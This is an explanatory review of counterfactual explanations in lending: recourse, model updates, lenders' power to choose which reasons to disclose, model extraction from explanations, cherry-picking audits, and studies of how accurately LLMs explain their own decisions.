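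Researchers have mostly responded by giving applicants more options or asking them what they want. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different counterfactuals. Cheon and colleagues describe a version of their score that accounts for how hard each change would be, if someone can supply that information. Offering both routes would help the invented applicant, because she knows about the health insurance and the lender does not. But she would not learn from either route that changing jobs would reset her years of employment to zero.

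Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose remedying that omission with an explanation card, which states the advice and the conditions under which it holds. In their example, from a model trained on German data, the card's advice is to open a savings account with 100 marks. The card also states that more savings will not hurt and that housing makes no difference, but that opening a checking account or changing jobs could undo the benefit. The invented lender's card would need only one extra sentence, stating that $5,000 more is enough if the applicant keeps her job.

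### Models that change, reverse or set a price

Advice takes time to follow, and lenders retrain their models when the economy or their borrowers change. If the lender raises the passing mark to 75 while the applicant waits her six months, she will score 70 and fail again. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) tested this problem by generating advice from one model and checking it against a second model trained on newer, corrected or geographically different data. In the bail data, the old and new models were similarly accurate on both sets of records, yet a significant amount of the old model's advice was invalid under the new one. A lender therefore cannot assume that its earlier advice still works just because its model's predictions are still accurate.

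Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues would have the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that someone who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has since changed. Others try to find advice that will survive an update. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced a method called ROAR, which made advice much more durable in tests on lending and education data, without making it substantially harder to follow. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) repeats the common criticism that methods preparing for the worst possible update are too cautious. An applicant told to stay two more years in case the passing mark rises may wait 18 months longer than necessary.

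Advice can fail even if the model stays the same, because people's circumstances change. In simulations, *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) found that advice failed more often as random variation in those circumstances increased, even though the researchers knew the causal relationships and kept them constant. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) examines cases where the lender has a limited amount to lend. People who follow the same good advice may then compete for the same loans.

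A model that is not monotonic creates a different problem. Taylor's residence schedule was one example, and Cheon and colleagues found others by training a more complex model on a dataset of about 120,000 borrowers. One refused applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her at 66%, refused her at 55%, and approved her again at anything below about 50%. Someone paying off her cards month by month could qualify in March and be refused in April. For another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, the only change in income that would have led to approval was a drop of at least $581.

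Barocas and colleagues thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn, or be allowed to learn, to reward a lower income. Cheon and colleagues show that a model can easily learn this from ordinary data. Lenders may still not allow it, since many already force their models to be monotonic. This is one of the few problems here with a known fix, though the fix gives lenders less freedom in designing their models.

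Finally, lenders decide what interest rate to charge as well as whether to lend. Suppose 70 points earns the applicant a loan at 20% interest and 85 points earns one at 10%. If she follows the advice to wait six months, she will get the loan at 20%. She needs two more years or $20,000 more income to get the 10% rate, and if the lender does not tell her this, she may think 20% is the only rate on offer.

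### When language models explain themselves

All of these methods calculate an explanation by examining the model. A lender that used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, could instead ask it what would have changed its decision, but the answer might be wrong about the model.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven language models to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. They collected each model's prediction for every combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each one. When they asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that reversed the prediction but changed the features much more than necessary. To bring a house above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the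 data 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models tended to propose changes that were too small. On the income task, the share of answers that worked fell from 97% to 36%. The invented applicant might be told that she needs to earn $200,000 when much less would do, or that another $1,000 would be enough when it wouldn't.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven models on six datasets, one of which included loan decisions. Success varied widely by task, and on math problems most models produced a working counterfactual less than 10% of the time. A model's answer to its own revised question could also change depending on whether the earlier conversation was still in its context, which should have made no difference.

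Larger models do better on at least one measure. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models classify film reviews and pairs of sentences, then edit the text to reverse their own answers. On the reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its results, but their test was harder because it compared each answer with the smallest change that would have worked. Newer models have since overtaken the ones both teams used. The rise with size suggests that current models will more often find a change that works, but it is weaker evidence about whether they will find the smallest.

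People may still learn something from these explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that reading a model's explanation helped people predict its answers to altered questions, although the benefit depended on how the questions were altered. A lender has little reason to rely on such explanations, because it has the model and can test a proposed change before telling the applicant anything. This would catch the useless advice to earn another $1,000, though the lender would still have to test smaller changes to find that she does not need $200,000.

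## Who chooses which reasons are disclosed

A lender that sends a short explanation must omit most of its model, and the lender chooses what to omit. Barocas and colleagues argue that better algorithms cannot remove the tensions this creates.

### Advice that requires prying

According to Barocas and colleagues, an explanation can respect a person's autonomy in two senses. In the practical sense, it gives her information she can act on. In the moral sense, it gives her the reasons for a decision about her, which she deserves to know whether or not she can use them.

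The practical sense leads to what they call the autonomy paradox. The hypothetical lender could recommend that the applicant get a raise or stay in her job six more months. It cannot tell which would suit her unless it knows whether she is ill, has a new baby or an aging parent to look after, or is saving to go back to school. If it guesses, it decides what is good for her, but if it finds out, perhaps from her social media, it intrudes on her privacy, which is itself part of autonomy.

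The damage could spread beyond the one applicant. If lenders could see people's friendships, people would have a reason to hide or change their friends for the sake of their credit. Barocas and colleagues rely here on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting.

Barocas and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. Someone who finds the full model overwhelming might gladly tell a lender about her life in return for good advice. Clients already tell lawyers about private matters, hand over important decisions and often get answers they can't understand, yet hardly anyone thinks they lose their autonomy by doing so. But a lawyer must act in the client's interests, and a lender has no such duty. The comparison suggests that sharing information is less of a problem than sharing it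 with someone who may use it against you.

The paradox also applies mostly to advice. A lender can tell an applicant what counted most against her if it knows its own model, without knowing her family plans, but it still has to choose which reasons to give.

### The power to pick the reasons

The invented lender charges 20% interest at 70 points and 10% at 85, so it has to choose which rate its advice will help the applicant get. It could ask her which she wants, or choose the rate it thinks is right for her. It could also choose 20% because that loan is more profitable. She couldn't detect this from the advice, since waiting six months would in fact get her a loan. Barocas and colleagues point out that neither the law nor the technical proposals settle this choice or many like it, so an explanation meant to give the applicant some power also gives the lender more power.

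Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, compared ten counterfactual algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm found no explanation. Another changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another only the applicant's other investments, and one changed all 14 features, including sex. A lender could therefore get almost any feature into or out of an explanation by switching algorithms. It could also adjust an algorithm's settings, or rerun one that involves chance until it liked the result. Each explanation would still be technically correct. Goethals and colleagues suggest that a lender might do this to hide discrimination or increase its profits, but they did not test whether lenders do.

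Explanation methods often disagree in practice. In a small survey reported in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 14 of 19 practitioners said they encountered such disagreement in their daily work. Goethals and colleagues note that most developers choose between conflicting explanations by arbitrary rules such as personal preference. When a developer always uses a favorite method, the reasons an applicant receives depend on the developer's taste, even though the developer isn't manipulating anyone.

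Careful methods also involve a choice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for credit notices. The procedure compares a refused applicant with an approved profile and divides the difference in their risk scores among the factors. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 points equally, so credit history and credit use get 2 each, and a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries.

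Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor would. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

The lender could instead rank each factor by how much correcting it alone would help, but this also fails when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one changes nothing, so neither would be listed. Shanklin and colleagues think the purposes of credit notices settle part of the question. They favor comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, whereas the bank's researchers illustrated their procedure with a much stronger profile. But Shanklin and colleagues find no legal rule for dividing a joint effect among the factors.

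### Helpful explanations and secret models

A lender could leave the choice to the applicant by sending her several counterfactuals, or by letting her try out changes in an online tool like Credit Karma's credit score simulator. She could then take her health and family into account without telling the lender about them. But each answer reveals something about where the model separates approvals from denials. Barocas and colleagues warned that enough answers could reveal the whole model, so firms worried about copying or gaming would be unlikely to allow much exploration.

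Counterfactual explanations can let someone copy a lender's model. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that for linear models, which are common in banking, one counterfactual can be enough to recover the entire model if the lender measures distance in a straight line. If the lender instead adds up the changes in each feature, copying the model takes at most one more counterfactual than there are features, or at most three for the invented lender.

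More complex models can also be copied using their explanations. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, built copies of neural networks from 400 queries each, receiving counterfactuals only for refusals. On four datasets, the copies agreed with the originals in 94% to 99% of test cases on average. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, rebuilt models based on decision trees with perfect agreement, using far fewer queries than earlier methods.

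All three teams assumed that someone could freely submit made-up applications, and two also assumed that each answer was the nearest counterfactual. A real applicant usually gets an explanation only of her own case. The risk is therefore greatest with interactive tools, though a lender could limit the number of tries, and with simple linear models, because even a few precise answers reveal a lot about them.

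Copying a model can also help applicants. Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that people could pool their explanations, build a copy of the model and check their chances before applying. This is useful because applying for a credit card can lower a credit score. Someone with a copy could also test her plans without telling the lender anything, which would largely avoid the autonomy paradox. Secrecy mainly protects the lender, and the EU ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* shows that the law need not always give priority to the lender's secrets.

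### Three remedies and their limits

Barocas and colleagues propose that decision makers should, at the very least, disclose how they generate explanations, and that the law on credit notices should require this. Regulation B still lets the lender choose the method, and Shanklin and colleagues explain that the official commentary requires neither of its two example methods. The European judgment requires an account of the procedure behind a decision, but that account can omit how the organization chose which explanation to give.

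Disclosure would also be hard to police. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender called Bob who says he prefers explanations that change the fewest features. He tells Alice that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He does not tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man, even though that explanation changes only one feature.

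Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could catch someone like Bob. Using a standard income dataset, they secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When Bob claimed to choose the explanation with the smallest overall change, an auditor with access to all his code could catch him from ten cases. When he claimed to change as few features as possible, the auditor could detect the deception in none of the first ten cases and only 8 of the first 100.

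Cheating was even harder to detect when the random settings were not fixed. In 25 of 100 comparisons, explanations that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average than unrestricted ones, so an auditor could not treat a high average as a sign of cheating.

Hinns and colleagues conclude that standard, reproducible procedures are a better safeguard than trying to detect cheating afterwards. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) propose that developers register their methods and assumptions in advance and follow them, as some scientists do to avoid searching their data for a publishable result. This would prevent a lender from choosing its rule after seeing the answers, but the lender could still try several methods in private and register the one it liked best. A regulator could prevent this by prescribing a single method, though it would then have to decide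 questions such as how to divide a joint effect, and some applicants would get less useful notices.

Barocas and colleagues also suggest exploring fiduciary duties, which oblige someone in a position of trust to act in another person's best interests. They think these duties suit explanations especially well, because an applicant may be unable to work out a sensible plan and the lender may profit from steering her. Under such a duty, the invented lender could not use its advice to steer her toward the 20% loan just because it earns more.

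Such a duty would conflict with the lender's own interest in the deal, and its officers already owe a fiduciary duty to shareholders, who benefit from the higher rate. Loyal advice would still require knowledge of the applicant's life, so the duty would make the intrusion safer without removing the need for it. Legal scholars were already debating a similar duty for companies that hold personal data, and Lina Khan and David Pozen were among the skeptics. For now, the American notice rules that Shanklin and colleagues describe require a lender's reasons to be accurate, but a lender can meet that standard while choosing the reasons that suit it.

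The remaining proposal from Barocas and colleagues is to study what people do with explanations, by following applicants over time to see which paths led to approval and by talking to people about how they deal with credit models, as Malte Ziewitz and Ranjit Singh have done. This would replace some of the lender's guesses with evidence. But past approvals can be misleading, because people who were approved after a raise may also have had savings or family help, and the lender may have changed its model since.

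The experiments on disagreement, cherry-picking and copying do not fill this gap, because the researchers ran algorithms on datasets and did not follow borrowers. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reports that some analysts consider the notices rarely actionable or consumer-friendly. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out that user studies can show whether people understand an explanation, but not whether it contains the main reasons for the decision. Alice found Bob's explanation reasonable, followed it and got her loan two years later.

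### Recourse or understanding

Bob's advice worked for Alice, and some philosophers would count that heavily in its favor. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argued in 2020 that recourse is valuable because it helps people direct their lives over time, not just because it can reverse one refusal. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh say this argument starts from the fact that people make long-term plans that depend on many smaller ones. Someone who hopes to buy a home in five years needs to know which steps will reliably get her a mortgage. A person with recourse knows this and can get decisions reversed in a range of circumstances.

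Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply that an explanation should first help people understand the decision. They imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old man a loan mainly because of his age. The bank could truthfully tell him either that he would have got the loan if he were five to ten years younger, or that he would have got it with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. Only the second explanation offers recourse, but it hides the role of his age, which might give him grounds to challenge the decision. It also makes the refusal look like his own failure, much as Selbst and Barocas feared for the refused renter.

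Advice about debt tells the man something true about the model, so it arguably gives him some understanding. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh respond with the example of a fire that spreads through an apartment building because the landlord used illegally flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had lined their walls with fountains instead of furniture and books. The tenants would learn something about fire, but not what they most needed to know.

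The two sides are closer than this suggests. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would let the bank send both explanations, as long as it always included the main reason and called the other a recommendation. Understanding a decision can also help people plan, since a man who knows his age is the obstacle can try another bank instead of spending years paying off debt to satisfy this one.

Identifying the main reason is harder. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh offer no method for it and admit that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool. In the example based on the Wells Fargo procedure, credit history and credit use together added more risk than any other factor, but neither added any without the other. A lender that put understanding first would still have to decide whether to list both, one or neither.
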